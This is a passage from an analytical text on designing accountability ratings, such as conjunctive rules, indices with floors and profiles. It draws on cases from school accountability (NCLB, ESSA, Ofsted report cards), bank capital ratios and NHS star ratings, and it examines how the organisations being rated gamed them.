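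The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, required states to use more than test scores. States have mostly chosen measures that are easier to collect. They most often added attendance, which schools already record, and only four states' plans mentioned college outcomes.

A measure that predicts adult success may predict it less well once schools are judged on it. Pupils who now enter college have usually chosen to go and prepared for it. If a high school signs up everyone for a college that many soon leave, the school's college entry rate will rise without the same benefit to the pupils. Harris and Liu expect this kind of problem with attendance, and acknowledge that schools have less control over college entry than over graduation.

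They also used Louisiana records to test how much adding a measure changes ratings. Across high schools, test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with graduation rates, and college entry had a correlation of 0.62 with test scores and 0.73 with graduation rates. When they added college entry and gave all three measures equal weight, 71 percent of schools kept the same letter grade and the rest moved by one grade. Part of this movement came from the new weights, since test scores and graduation rates each fell from half of the total to a third.

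Each additional measure usually makes less difference. In simulated data where every pair of measures had a correlation of 0.9, the share of schools with unchanged ratings leveled off after the fourth measure. Harris and Liu conclude that adding measures to those they studied would probably change few decisions and might not be worth the cost.

Long lists of indicators have serious drawbacks. Each indicator takes time to collect, may add noise and gives people another target to game. Long lists are also hard to follow. A teacher faced with ten equally weighted measures may not know which to focus on.

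But a measure can influence behavior without changing many ratings. Now that nearly every new vehicle earns a good rating on both sides, the passenger-side test hardly affects how IIHS ranks them. If the institute stopped running it, carmakers could again save money by reinforcing only the driver's side.

The Louisiana analysis can't detect this kind of effect. Harris and Liu simulated a policy in which the state took over the lowest-rated 5 percent of New Orleans schools each year for four years. Adding college entry to the ratings slightly improved the college results of the weakest fifth of schools, by 0.02 standard deviations. But the simulation changed only which schools the state took over, and did not model how the other schools might respond to the new measure, either by preparing more pupils for college or by gaming it.

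## Combining several measures into one decision

As the Louisiana ratings showed, a school's grade can depend on the weights as well as the measures. So even with good measures, the way a designer combines them affects who fails and what people do to avoid failing.

There are four main options. A conjunctive rule requires a pass on every measure. A compensatory rule adds or averages the results into an index, so a strong result on one measure can offset a weak result on another. An index with floors averages the results but also sets a minimum for some or all of them. A profile reports each measure separately and gives no overall grade.

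### One serious failure and one near miss

Suppose inspectors give three schools separate scores out of 100 for teaching, exam results, attendance, record-keeping and safety. The conjunctive rule requires at least 60 on every measure. The index requires an average of at least 60, and the index with floors also requires at least 40 on every measure.

| School | Scores, in the order above | Average | Conjunctive rule | Index | Index with floors |
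|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65, 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 85, 85, 85, 85, 20 | 72 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | 75, 75, 75, 58, 75 | 71.6 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

School B is unsafe, while School C keeps slightly untidy records. The index gives them almost the same score and passes both, while the conjunctive rule fails both. Only the index with floors fails School B and passes School C.

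The index also lets an easy gain on one measure hide the danger at School B. If the school's record-keeping score had been 20 the year before, its average would have been 59 and it would have failed. It could then have passed comfortably by tidying its files and raising that score to 85, without making any child safer. An equally weighted index gives the same credit for a point on any measure, so a school does best to pursue the points that are easiest to gain.

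Under the conjunctive rule, School B must improve safety to pass. But a school that sees no hope of reaching 60 on one measure gains nothing from improving the other four. Each of the five cutoffs is also a pass mark, with its own group of schools just below it. Floors are pass marks too, though fewer schools score close to a low floor.

A profile would show the 20 for safety to anyone who looked. It would not decide what to do about it.

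### The odds of passing everything

Conjunctive rules, which require a candidate to pass every test, fail many sound candidates. A candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing all ten. With only five tests, and pass marks low enough that the same candidate passes each one 99% of the time, the chance of passing them all rises to 95% (0.99⁵).

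Independent failures are the worst case for the candidate. If the same bad day or weakness caused every failure, the candidate would pass all ten tests 95% of the time. Most real sets of measures are somewhere in between. Adding measures that fail in different ways makes it harder for one trick to beat them all, as the last section explained, but it also moves the pass rate under a conjunctive rule closer to 60%.

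Allowing one retake of each test raises the sound candidate's chance of passing every test from 60% to 98%. It also raises the chance for a weak candidate, who has only a 60% chance on each test, from 0.6% to 17%, even though that candidate knows no more than before.

When scores are noisy, School A's chance of passing depends heavily on the rule. If its true quality is 65 on every measure and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, it reaches 60 on any one measure 69% of the time, but on all five only 16% of the time. It passes the index 87% of the time, because averaging cancels much of the noise. Adding floors at 40 lowers that only to about 85%. Floors therefore fail few additional sound candidates if they are well below the level such candidates usually reach, but a floor close to that level works like a pass mark in a conjunctive rule.

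### No Child Left Behind and its exceptions

No Child Left Behind applied a conjunctive rule to groups of pupils as well as to subjects. Each state set yearly targets for the share of pupils who were proficient in English and mathematics, rising to 100% in 2014. A school had to meet these targets overall and for every sizeable group defined by race, poverty, disability or command of English. Congress wanted to stop schools from hiding weak groups behind a good average, and the rule as written did that.

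It also made failure very common, and the law and the states added exceptions. The best known was "safe harbor", which passed a group that missed its target if the share of pupils below proficient had fallen by a tenth since the previous year. Ho and Polikoff describe a school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75%. Under safe harbor, the school needs only five more proficient pupils, a tenth of the 50 who are not proficient, instead of 25. California also applied a 75% confidence interval to the safe harbor target, which reduced the five to two.

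This meant that a school with no hope of reaching the main target could still pass by coaching two pupils just below the line. It could also keep passing this way for years. A school that started with 50% of its pupils passing and cut the share who failed by exactly a tenth every year would have only 83% passing after ten years. In 2011, two-thirds of California schools used safe harbor to meet at least one target.

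A confidence interval normally shows how precise an estimate is. States used it to lower the target, and lowered it most where the figures were least precise. With a one-sided 95% interval, for example, a group of 300 pupils would meet a 75% target with 71% proficient, while a group of 30 would meet it with 63% (19 pupils). The adjustment protects a school from failing through bad luck, which the arithmetic above suggests it needed, but it also lets a small group pass when it is genuinely weak.

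Schools had no separate target for groups below a minimum size, which each state set. The minimums ranged from 5 to 100 pupils, and the most common was 30. Under a minimum of 30, a school with 29 pupils from low-income families had no separate target for them, although their results still counted in the school's overall figure. When California lowered its minimum from 100 to 30, the average number of groups a school was accountable for rose from 3.65 to 5.44. The share of multiracial pupils at schools where their group was too small to report fell from 80% to 28%.

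Neither 30 nor 100 is obviously the right minimum group size. If each pupil has an 80% chance of being proficient and the target is 75%, a group of 30 would miss the target by luck alone 24% of the time, and a group of 100 about 9% of the time. A low minimum makes more groups visible but fails more schools by accident. It also gives schools near the minimum a reason to keep a group one pupil short, for instance by being slow to record a disability. This last point is an inference from the incentive.

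Under the federal rule, strength could not offset weakness, but the exceptions determined which weaknesses counted. Ho and Polikoff cite research showing that Kentucky, which used a minimum of 60 and confidence intervals, had 75% fewer failing schools than it would have had under stricter choices. Another study concluded that school failure had as much to do with small differences in how states applied the law as with how schools performed.

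### Indices and the groups that disappear

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 moved most states toward a compensatory rule. The act requires states to measure academic achievement, graduation, progress in learning English, a second academic result such as growth, and at least one other sign of school quality. According to Ho and Polikoff, 36 states combine their measures into a summary rating, such as a letter grade or a score out of 100, and the weights vary widely.

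Under the old law, one group of pupils' poor results could cause a whole school to fail. Reviewers found that most states' new plans based ratings on the whole school's results, with almost no attention to groups. Advocates for pupils with disabilities complained that 33 states did not explicitly consider groups' performance when rating schools.

An average hides a small group's scores because they have little effect on it. In a school of 200 pupils, 20 of whom have disabilities, a 20-point fall in their average score lowers the school's average by two points. The other 180 pupils can make up for it by gaining just over two points each. If the average score counts for only a third of the school's rating, the rating falls by less than one point even without those gains.

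Some states instead combine several weak groups into one "super-subgroup". This brings in pupils whose own group would be too small to count. But the super-subgroup's average, like the overall average, can hide a decline in one group if another improves.

The law is not purely compensatory, however. States must also list any high school with a graduation rate below 67%, whatever its other results, and schools with low-performing groups. The graduation rule is a strict floor. The rule on groups could be one too, depending on how a state defines low performance. Parents can't tell from a B grade alone whether a school is on the list.

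### California's dashboard

Until 2013, California used a single index, based only on test scores, that ran from 200 to 1,000 with a target of 800. The state dashboard that replaced it gives a school one of five colors on each of several measures, including English, mathematics, chronic absence, suspensions and English learners' progress. The color depends on the current result and how it has changed.

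Heather Hough and Michael Kirst argued for the dashboard in Education Next's *California's Dashboard Data Will Guide Improvement*. Kirst was president of the state's board of education, so he was defending his own policy. Their main evidence came from six large California school districts that already collected many measures. Researchers there averaged four academic measures with equal weights and identified the lowest-scoring schools, as federal rules would have required. The index identified every school that was weak on every measure, but only 40% of the schools in the bottom 5% for academic performance, 45% for growth, 38% for graduation and 22% for English language proficiency.

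These figures show that an average can hide a serious weakness, but they make averaging look worse than it is. Part of the shortfall arises because the list is limited to 5% of schools. If the bottom 5% on each of the four measures were entirely different schools, 20% of schools would be at the bottom on something, and a list of 5% could include at most a quarter of them. The groups overlapped little in these districts. Among elementary and middle schools in the bottom 5% for either performance or growth, only 13% were in the bottom 5% for both. A dashboard lets officials decide which kind of weakness matters most, but it doesn't make the list longer.

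Hough and Kirst propose combining the measures in tiers. A state could, for example, select only schools with both low results and low growth, then give priority to those with poor attendance or a poor climate. This is still a combination rule and needs cut-offs, but the state has to say openly which weaknesses it will tolerate, whereas in an index that choice is implicit in the weights.

Profiles are also harder to interpret, and a full profile may leave parents unsure which differences between schools matter. Ho and Polikoff report that few people look at California's dashboard. They also describe a simulated school-choice experiment in which adding information to a report card made parents more satisfied but may have led them to choose less effective schools. However, a single grade may exaggerate the differences between schools. In other research, letter grades made people see a wider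 gap between good and bad schools than pass rates did.

### Ofsted's report cards

England recently made the same kind of change to school inspection. Ofsted used to give each state school an overall grade as well as grades for particular areas, and one failure could decide the overall grade. In 2022 its inspectors judged Caversham Primary School in Reading good in most areas but inadequate overall because it was ineffective at safeguarding (keeping pupils safe from harm). The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life before the report came out. Ofsted's reforms came after a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

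Ofsted stopped giving state schools overall grades in 2024 and replaced its old reports with report cards on 10 November 2025. As Whittaker explains in *Ofsted report cards*, inspectors now grade six core areas on five levels: "urgent improvement", "needs attention", "expected standard", "strong standard" and "exceptional". They judge safeguarding separately as met or not met, and don't combine the results into an overall grade.

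The first official results are in Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026), which covers 921 full inspections up to the end of March.

| Area | Expected standard or better | Urgent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 89% | 1% |
| Curriculum and teaching | 77% | 2% |
| Achievement | 70% | 3% |
| Attendance and behavior | 85% | 2% |
| Personal development and wellbeing | 95% | 1% |
| Leadership and governance | 85% | 2% |

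These schools were not typical. The 125 inspected in November had all volunteered, and Ofsted visits weaker schools more often than strong ones. These two biases have opposite effects.

#### How much the separate grades add

In 73% of the inspections, schools received a mix of grades across the six areas, but *Revealed* (2026), an investigation by the education magazine Tes, found that Ofsted had judged only 5% of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses. Both figures can be true because a school with three "expected" grades and three "strong" ones has a mix but no weakness.

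The official figures also show which areas overlap. Curriculum and teaching received the same grade as achievement in 80% of schools, compared with about 40% expected by chance, which is high because most schools get one of the same few grades. Achievement matched personal development in only 47% of schools, against about 36% by chance. A reader who knows the achievement grade therefore learns much more from the personal development grade than from the curriculum and teaching grade. *From Here to Maturity?*, an FE News opinion article about colleges, says the areas are "not remotely independent" and produce clusters of the same color. The school figures support that criticism for achievement and curriculum, but it is too strong for achievement and personal development.

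A profile also combines measures within each area. Ofsted first proposed separate grades for attendance and behavior, then merged them after consultation. One of the first schools to receive a report card, a primary in Hastings, got "needs attention" for the merged area because too many pupils were absent, although inspectors wrote that "pupils behave well". Its head told Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted publishes first school report cards*, that the grade obscured the school's strength in behavior. In effect, inspectors had applied a conjunctive rule to the two parts. Ofsted uses such a rule explicitly at the top of the scale, where a school must meet every "strong" standard in an area before inspectors will consider "exceptional".

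#### How the single verdict comes back

The intervention rules partly restore the old single verdict, because one "urgent improvement" grade puts a school in a formal category of concern, whatever its other grades. This happened to 4% of the schools, and 59% of those went into special measures, the more serious of the two categories. Safeguarding is a minimum requirement, but it rarely decided the outcome on its own. Only eight schools failed it, and all eight also got "urgent improvement" for leadership.

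Under a wider conjunctive rule, a school gets a monitoring inspection if any area is graded below "expected standard". At least 30% of schools should therefore get one, because that share fell short on achievement. If the six grades were independent, the figure would be 67%, and the real one is probably between the two. The consequence is mild, since inspectors return to look at the weak areas and can raise those grades. This fits the response to the failure better than a single label for the whole school does.

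Readers also combine the separate grades into one verdict. The report card opens with a colored summary of how many areas received each grade, which makes them easy to tally. In her article on the first 22 report cards, Chantler-Hicks called one London school the highest rated because of its five "exceptional" grades and two "strong" ones. Scott, a retired head, says in the opinion piece *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement* that a quick calculation usually makes the overall balance obvious. In *Our game of guess the grade was more baffling than we hoped*, Lyons, a former inspector, looked for a summary in the section on what it is like to be a pupil and was puzzled that pupils could "thrive" where teaching was not strong. FE News adds that colleges can now choose how to present their results. A college with one excellent grade will naturally display that grade on its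 website.

#### What the evaluations measured

In autumn 2026, Ofsted published interim findings from an independent evaluation by IFF Research, which surveyed leaders of schools, nurseries and colleges after their inspections and held focus groups. Of those who replied, 81% agreed that the report card accurately described what their provision was like for a child or learner, and more than six in ten said the inspection would help them improve. But even without an overall grade, four in ten, and nearly half in schools, said the inspection had harmed their own or their staff's mental wellbeing a fair amount or a lot.

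The evaluation collected leaders' views but did not measure whether schools were gaming the new system less. That would be hard to measure, because there is no separate measure to check inspectors' grades against and all schools moved to report cards within a few months.

The grades also partly reflect who attends the school. In the early results, 43% of schools with an above-average share of poor pupils fell short on achievement, compared with 16% of those with a below-average share (Chantler-Hicks, *Ofsted admits 'relationship' between disadvantage and 'achievement' judgment*). Under the any-area rule, schools in poor neighborhoods will therefore get far more monitoring visits. These visits may go where help is most needed, or they may penalize schools for their intake. Data on more than 3,000 inspections from the first full year confirmed the link and showed one for attendance and behavior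 too (Chantler-Hicks, *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, 2026). Ofsted planned to compare schools with similar ones to take more account of intake. By December 2026, the education secretary was working with Ofsted and the unions on changes to the framework (Chantler-Hicks, *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report*, 2026).

### Two capital ratios for one bank

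Bank regulators use a conjunctive rule with only two parts, chosen because the tricks that satisfy one tend not to satisfy the other. Both parts, set by the international standards known as Basel III, are minimums for capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The risk-weighted ratio compares capital with assets after scaling each asset by its estimated risk, so a government bond may count for nothing and a business loan for its full value. The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposures, whatever their risk.

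A bank with $1,000 billion of assets and an average risk weight of 20% has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it needs top-quality ("Tier 1") capital worth 8.5% of that amount, including a standard buffer, it must hold $17 billion, which gives little protection if the risk estimates are wrong. A leverage ratio of 3%, which ignores risk weights, requires $30 billion.

Each ratio can be gamed in an obvious way. A bank can satisfy the risk-weighted ratio by holding assets that the rules treat as safer than they are, or by using its own models to estimate lower risks. Neither helps with the leverage ratio. Under the leverage ratio, a bank can swap safe assets for risky ones without needing more capital, but the swap raises its risk-weighted capital requirement. In the example, the two requirements are equal when the average risk weight is about 35%. Below that, understating risk further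 saves the bank no capital.

This also means only one ratio usually affects a bank's decisions at a time. A bank at 20% has a reason to take on riskier assets until it reaches 35%, because doing so requires no extra capital. Having two requirements limits how far a bank can take either trick, but it doesn't remove the reward for both.

*The More the Merrier?* (2021), a Bank of England working paper by Marcus Buckmann and colleagues, applied simple cut-offs to large banks' figures from 2005 and 2006 to test which measures, alone or combined, would have flagged the banks that later failed in the financial crisis. When a rule had to catch a high proportion of the failures, a combination of the risk-weighted ratio, the leverage ratio and a measure of stable funding raised fewer false alarms than any one of them alone, and the cut-offs could be less strict.

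Adding requirements fails more sound candidates if the pass marks stay the same, as in the arithmetic of ten tests, but this result indicates that a designer who adds a good measure can lower the other pass marks. The study supports using a small set of different measures rather than a long list. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because most of the banks were not yet trying to meet all three requirements.

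Once the leverage ratio mattered, some banks found a way to game it that the risk-weighted ratio did little to prevent. Banks borrow and lend large sums overnight through repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. Repos carry little or no risk weight but count toward the leverage ratio. A bank with $30 billion of capital and $1,100 billion of exposures has a leverage ratio of 2.7%. If it lets $100 billion of repos lapse on the last day of the quarter, it can report 3.0% and resume them the next morning. Averaged over the 90 days of the quarter, the ratio would still round to 2.7%.

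The Bank for International Settlements' 2018 annual economic report described how banks cut back business around reporting dates to improve their ratios, a practice known as window dressing. Euro area banks, which reported quarter-end figures, cut their repo business sharply at those dates, and the swings had grown since banks began publishing leverage ratios in 2015. The swings were smaller among American and British banks, whose rules used averages. The comparison isn't controlled, but the timing is hard to explain any other way. Using averages instead of quarter-end figures apparently reduced window dressing, while adding a second ratio did not.

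American regulators have since weakened the leverage requirement. The largest US banks had to hold capital worth 5% of their exposures, and 6% at their insured subsidiaries. In November 2025 regulators finalized a rule, effective from April 2026, that replaced the fixed additions to the 3% minimum with smaller ones tied to each bank's importance to the financial system, with the total capped at 4% for insured subsidiaries. The regulators argued that the leverage ratio should be a backstop. When it was the tighter requirement, it discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds and gave them a reason to prefer riskier assets. Lowering it reduces that distortion, but makes the risk-weighted ratio the tighter requirement for more banks, which then gain more from low risk estimates.

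## Attaching consequences to the categories

A designer who sorts organizations into categories has to attach consequences to each one. For English schools, these range from a monitoring visit to a formal category of concern. Education researchers use the term differentiated accountability for systems whose categories carry different consequences. Schools work to stay out of a category mainly because of its consequences, so a designer who adds levels also has to decide how much depends on each.

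### What each boundary is worth

A boundary between categories matters to an organization to the extent that the consequences differ on either side of it. A boundary that has no consequences, and whose category names nobody cares about, changes no one's behavior. Once consequences are attached, the boundary becomes a new pass mark with its own near misses.

In the earlier calculation, raising a score by *d* points took *d*²/2 units of effort, so a pass mark worth 18 units attracted effort from those scoring up to six points below it. A regulator could instead divide the same 18 units among three widely spaced boundaries.

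| How the regulator divides the stake | Reach below each boundary, in points | Total reach |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 on one boundary | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 on each of three | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 16 on the lowest, 1 on each of the others | 5.7, 1.4, 1.4 | 8.5 |

When the stakes are equal at each boundary, managers spread their effort over more of the scale and face less pressure at any one point. The last design also has four categories, but managers have almost as strong an incentive to clear its lowest boundary as they had to clear the single pass mark. If they lose their jobs in the bottom category and the other categories bring only a better logo, they will treat the system as pass or fail.

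### Help, moving boundaries and how long a label lasts

A school in a low category can face a sanction, such as replacing the head teacher, or receive help, such as extra staff. Help does less damage than a sanction when bad luck puts a sound school in the wrong category. But help can reward failure. If schools in the lowest category get a large grant and those just above get nothing, a school just above has a reason to let its results fall. Publishing the category probably offsets this, because few heads would want the label even if it came with a grant.

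A boundary can be fixed, such as a score of 60, or relative, such as the lowest 5%. Every school can rise above a fixed boundary by improving, although officials can also let schools pass by lowering it. With a relative boundary, a state with 1,000 schools always has 50 on its list of the lowest 5%, however much they all improve. This suits a government that can afford to help only 50. But it also means one school's gaming harms another. If 20 of the 50 inflate their scores enough to leave the list, 20 others take their places, and those schools have a reason to inflate their own scores.

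The designer also has to decide how long a label lasts. Suppose a school's true quality is 62, the boundary is 60 and its yearly score has noise with a standard deviation of 3. The school has a 25% chance of falling below the boundary in any one year, and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in three years. If the label depends on a three-year average, the chance of falling below is 12%. However, a school that improves quickly then has to wait for its old results to drop out of the average, which weakens its reason to improve. Judging schools on a single year and keeping the label for three is probably the worst combination, because schools then know which year to game.

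### The waivers of 2011

By 2011 Congress had failed to agree on a replacement for No Child Left Behind, and states were clearly not going to meet the law's target of 100% proficiency by 2014. The US Department of Education offered states waivers from that target and from the law's escalating sanctions. In return, states had to adopt new academic standards and a system of differentiated accountability. Most states applied and got a waiver.

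The federal rules required states to identify two categories of struggling schools among those that received federal money for teaching poor pupils (Title I schools). "Priority" schools were the lowest-performing group. They had to make up at least 5% of Title I schools, and they faced a demanding, prescriptive set of reforms. "Focus" schools had to make up at least another 10%. For this category, states were to choose schools that contributed to achievement gaps between groups of pupils, or high schools where the graduation rate had been below 60% for several years. Reforms at Focus schools were supposed to fit each school's needs, and the rules specified little about them. The accountability requirements came with no extra money.

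Researchers studied the results in Michigan, Louisiana and Kentucky with regression discontinuity designs, which compare organizations just above and just below a cut-off. A Louisiana school that scored 74.9 got an F and became a Focus school, while one that scored 75.1 got a D and did not. The two schools were practically alike, so if later results differ consistently across many such pairs, the likely cause is the label and whatever came with it.

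This comparison can miss the category's effect because schools just above the line know they could fall below it next year. If they work as hard to stay out of the category as schools below the line do to leave it, the study will show no difference between the groups, even though the category has changed what both do.

### An F without much help

Louisiana had given its schools one to five stars, but the public complained that the system was hard to understand. The legislature therefore ordered letter grades, which the state first announced in October 2011. When the waiver came, Louisiana made every school in its state-run Recovery School District a Priority school. All other schools with an F, and high schools with low graduation rates, became Focus schools. The state thus chose Focus schools for poor overall results, not for achievement gaps.

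Dee and Dizon-Ross (2017), in *School Performance, Accountability and Waiver Reforms*, followed 1,158 ordinary public schools, 94 of them Focus schools, for three years. They measured the state's School Performance Score, which mostly reflected test results and had a maximum of 150. The first-year average was 82. The table shows estimates from the version of their model that fits the full sample best, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

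| School year | Estimated effect of Focus status, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | −0.9 | −5.3 to 3.4 |
| 2013–14 | 0.7 | −4.8 to 6.2 |
| 2014–15 | −3.5 | −8.5 to 1.5 |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. A simpler straight-line model gave a significant fall of 3.9 points in the third year, but the economists discounted this result because the model fitted the data poorly and the effect disappeared when they looked only at schools closer to the cut-off. They also found no effect on the share of proficient pupils in any of four subjects.

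Dee and Dizon-Ross argue that the reforms had at best a modest effect, because the top of the first-year interval is only about a fifth of a standard deviation of school scores. The top of the second-year interval is about a third of a standard deviation, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement that year.

The label was meant to bring each school a needs review and support from state teams. In August 2013, federal monitors reported that Louisiana had shown no evidence of targeted reforms in its Focus schools. The state called its capacity "extremely limited", and its support teams served all schools. So the main difference between schools on either side of the line may have been the public F grade.

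Of the 115 schools that received an F in 2011, 38 had closed by the following year and charter organizations had taken over another four. These schools dropped out before the study began, so it can't show whether closing the weakest schools helped their pupils. For the schools that remained, the state kept changing what the grades meant. It raised the cut-off for an F from 65 to 75 in the second year. Then, from 2013–14, it replaced fixed cut-offs with relative ones, adjusted to keep the distribution of grades the same as the year before, because it feared that new academic standards would lower scores. The head of a teachers' union dismissed the grades as "simple labels for complex problems", and by 2015 candidates for governor wanted to pause them.

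Low grades had produced better results in Florida and New York City. Dee and Dizon-Ross cite research in which schools that received them went on to improve, in New York within a year. Florida gave its F schools help as well as sanctions. Louisiana's experience suggests that a letter grade alone is not enough to improve schools, especially when they doubt that it means anything. The state has still kept letter grades. Its revised system, described in the Louisiana Department of Education's *Grow. Achieve. Thrive*, measures pupils' progress, their proficiency and their preparation for life after school.

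### A smaller gap in Michigan and higher scores in Kentucky

Michigan followed the federal design more closely and chose its Focus schools for their achievement gaps. In a 2017 working paper, Steven Hemelt and Brian Jacob found that neither the Focus nor the Priority label had an appreciable effect on staffing, on which pupils attended or on achievement. The result for Priority schools is surprising because the federal rules required much more of them than of Focus schools.

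The published version of *How Does an Accountability Program that Targets Achievement Gaps Affect Student Performance?* (Hemelt and Jacob, 2020) reports some evidence of a small, short-lived reduction in the mathematics gap within Focus schools. The gap narrowed because higher-achieving pupils did worse, with no improvement among lower-achieving pupils.

A gap measure rewards that outcome as much as the one its designers wanted. If a school's stronger pupils average 80 and its weaker ones 40, the 40-point gap falls to 38 whether the weaker pupils rise to 42 or the stronger ones drop to 78. The study doesn't show that any school held its best pupils back on purpose. Teachers may just have moved time and attention away from them, without much benefit to the others. A state could prevent this by counting a smaller gap as success only when the weaker pupils' scores have risen.

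Bonilla and Dee (2017) found in *The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers* that Focus status in Kentucky raised mathematics achievement by 17% and reading achievement by 9%. The gains were among the pupils the reform targeted. These effects are large, but percentages can't be compared directly with Louisiana's points.

Two features of Kentucky's design may explain the difference. The state gave Focus schools unusually explicit guidance, built around a process for planning schoolwide improvement. It also judged them on a super-subgroup, which Bonilla and Dee suggest gave schools less reason to aim their reforms at one narrow group.

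| State | How it chose Focus schools | Pressure | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Low scores overall | A public F, with cut-offs that changed | Planned, but little sign of it in schools | No measurable effect |
| Michigan | Largest achievement gaps | The federal label | Flexible, under the federal rules | Slightly smaller gap, no gain for weaker pupils |
| Kentucky | Low scores in a combined group | The federal label | Explicit planning process | Substantial gains |

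The pattern suggests that support works better than pressure, since Louisiana's schools faced the most public label and gained nothing measurable from it. But the comparison covers only three states, which also differed in other ways, and researchers did not assign how much help each state gave. Within Kentucky, some evidence suggests that school planning and better teacher training contributed to the gains, though Dee and Dizon-Ross say the key drivers remain unknown.

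In *Learning from the Past*, Dee concludes more broadly that reform depends on whether states and districts can set out clear strategies and carry the guidance into classrooms. He doubts that the Every Student Succeeds Act does much to build that ability. The act kept categories much like Priority and Focus. It also requires evidence for the reforms in some of the schools it targets, but it defines evidence so broadly that the requirement may mean little.

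### Whether the labels led to gaming

These studies measured achievement, staffing and the make-up of schools, and provide little direct evidence about gaming. Their achievement figures come from the states' own tests, without an audit measure. Some of Kentucky's gain could therefore be score inflation, which accounted for much of the gain on an earlier Kentucky test. The lack of an effect in Louisiana doesn't rule out gaming, since schools on both sides of the line could have been gaming to the same extent.

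In the Louisiana study, enrollment and the proportions of poor, Black and Hispanic pupils did not shift at Focus schools, so there is no sign that these schools pushed out large numbers of pupils. But losing three or four weak pupils would hardly change school-wide percentages.

The economists also checked whether schools bunched just above the cut-off of 75, because a regression discontinuity design is unreliable if schools can choose their side of the line. They found no significant jump in the number of schools at the cut-off, but their estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the density of schools just above the line could have been anywhere from about a third lower to 60% higher than just below it. The test also used scores from 2011–12, the year the cut-off rose by ten points, when schools had had little chance to learn where to aim. Running the same test on later scores would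 reveal more about how schools responded to the label.

### Stars for hospitals

England's National Health Service provides much more direct evidence of gaming. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) between zero and three stars a year, and it later extended the ratings to ambulance services. The rating had several levels and drew on dozens of indicators, as reformers usually recommend. But a small set of key targets, mostly about waiting times, largely determined the rating, and a trust that did badly on them could get no stars however well it did on the other indicators.

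A three-star trust gained more freedom from central control. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In the earlier table's terms, most of the stake was on the lowest boundary, between zero stars and one.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of the response in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. At some services, the number of recorded responses peaked at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Traffic and distance vary too much for crews to arrive just inside the limit so often, which suggested that the records had been altered. An official inspectorate found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. A service that reached 70% of its calls on time would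 have needed to alter only 50 records in every thousand to meet the target.

Services could also reach the target by choosing when to start the clock and which emergencies to count as life-threatening, without changing any recorded times. They started the clock at different points, and the share of emergencies they put in the life-threatening category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Some of this variation may have been honest disagreement, but it made the published figures hard to compare.

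Hospitals had similar opportunities. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and those who waited longest may be keener to reply, but 19 percentage points is a large difference for faulty memory to explain.

At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met the target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years. This is distortion, since the waiting times for new patients could be accurate, and it is much more serious than rounding down an ambulance time.

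Defenders of the ratings reply that waiting times really did fall. Ambulance services had had the eight-minute target since 1996, but in 2000 some reached only 40% of the most urgent calls in time. After the target began to count toward the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. The target had hardly changed, so attaching consequences to it must have caused much of the rise, whether by changing the service or the records.

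Comparisons with Scotland help separate the two. Scotland's health service was similar but did not publish star ratings or threaten managers in the same way. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared the two countries and found that England's targets reduced waits for planned treatment without apparent harm to other aspects of care. This is better evidence of real improvement than England's figures alone, but an average across hospitals can still hide a disaster at one of them, and the finding doesn't extend to ambulance times.

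### Strong and weak consequences

The star ratings carried much stronger consequences than the waivers. England threatened managers' jobs, which led to both shorter waits and false records. Louisiana attached little distinct support to a label that many people distrusted, and saw no measurable change. Publishing results with no label or sanction may do even less. Dee and Dizon-Ross cite research suggesting that such reporting was ineffective in American states before No Child Left Behind.

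Helping schools improve can make it possible to get improvement without gaming, as a small extension of the earlier model shows. Suppose a school earns *b* for each point on its score, and either improving or gaming by *x* points costs *x*²/2. Each is then worth at most *b*²/2 to the school, minus any set-up cost. Suppose gaming has a set-up cost of 0.5, for the risk of getting caught, and real improvement has one of 2, because the school must first retrain its teachers. The school will start to game once *b* passes 1, but won't start to improve until *b* passes 2. If the state pays for most of the training and cuts that set-up cost to 0.125, improvement becomes worthwhile once *b* passes 0.5.

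| Reward per point | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Neither | Neither |
| 0.75 | Neither | Improvement only |
| 1.5 | Gaming only | Both |
| 3 | Both | Both |

Raising the stakes from a low level produces gaming before any improvement if schools get no help. With help, there is a range of moderate stakes in which schools improve without gaming. No such range exists where gaming takes almost no effort or risk. For example, an ambulance service that can retype a response time at no risk will do so for a very small reward. The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern is consistent with Kentucky's gains and with the lack of any in Louisiana, and it suggests spending on help before raising the stakes.

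A designer can also separate the sanction from the category. A low category could trigger an inspection, and only the inspectors' findings would put anyone's job at risk. A hospital could then no longer protect its chief executive's job just by moving a few records across a threshold, because inspectors might check the records. A sound organization that had a bad year could also show inspectors that it was sound. But inspections cost more than a formula, and they depend on inspectors' discretion, which is where the problems with New York's restaurant inspections began.

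## Protecting the measures after launch

People who are being rated keep adapting after a rating system starts, so its designer has to keep checking who supplies the data, whom they may leave out of the count, and how much they can learn in advance. The designer also has to decide when a measure is no longer useful. American nursing homes and British family doctors have both worked under elaborate rating systems for years, and researchers have studied how they responded.

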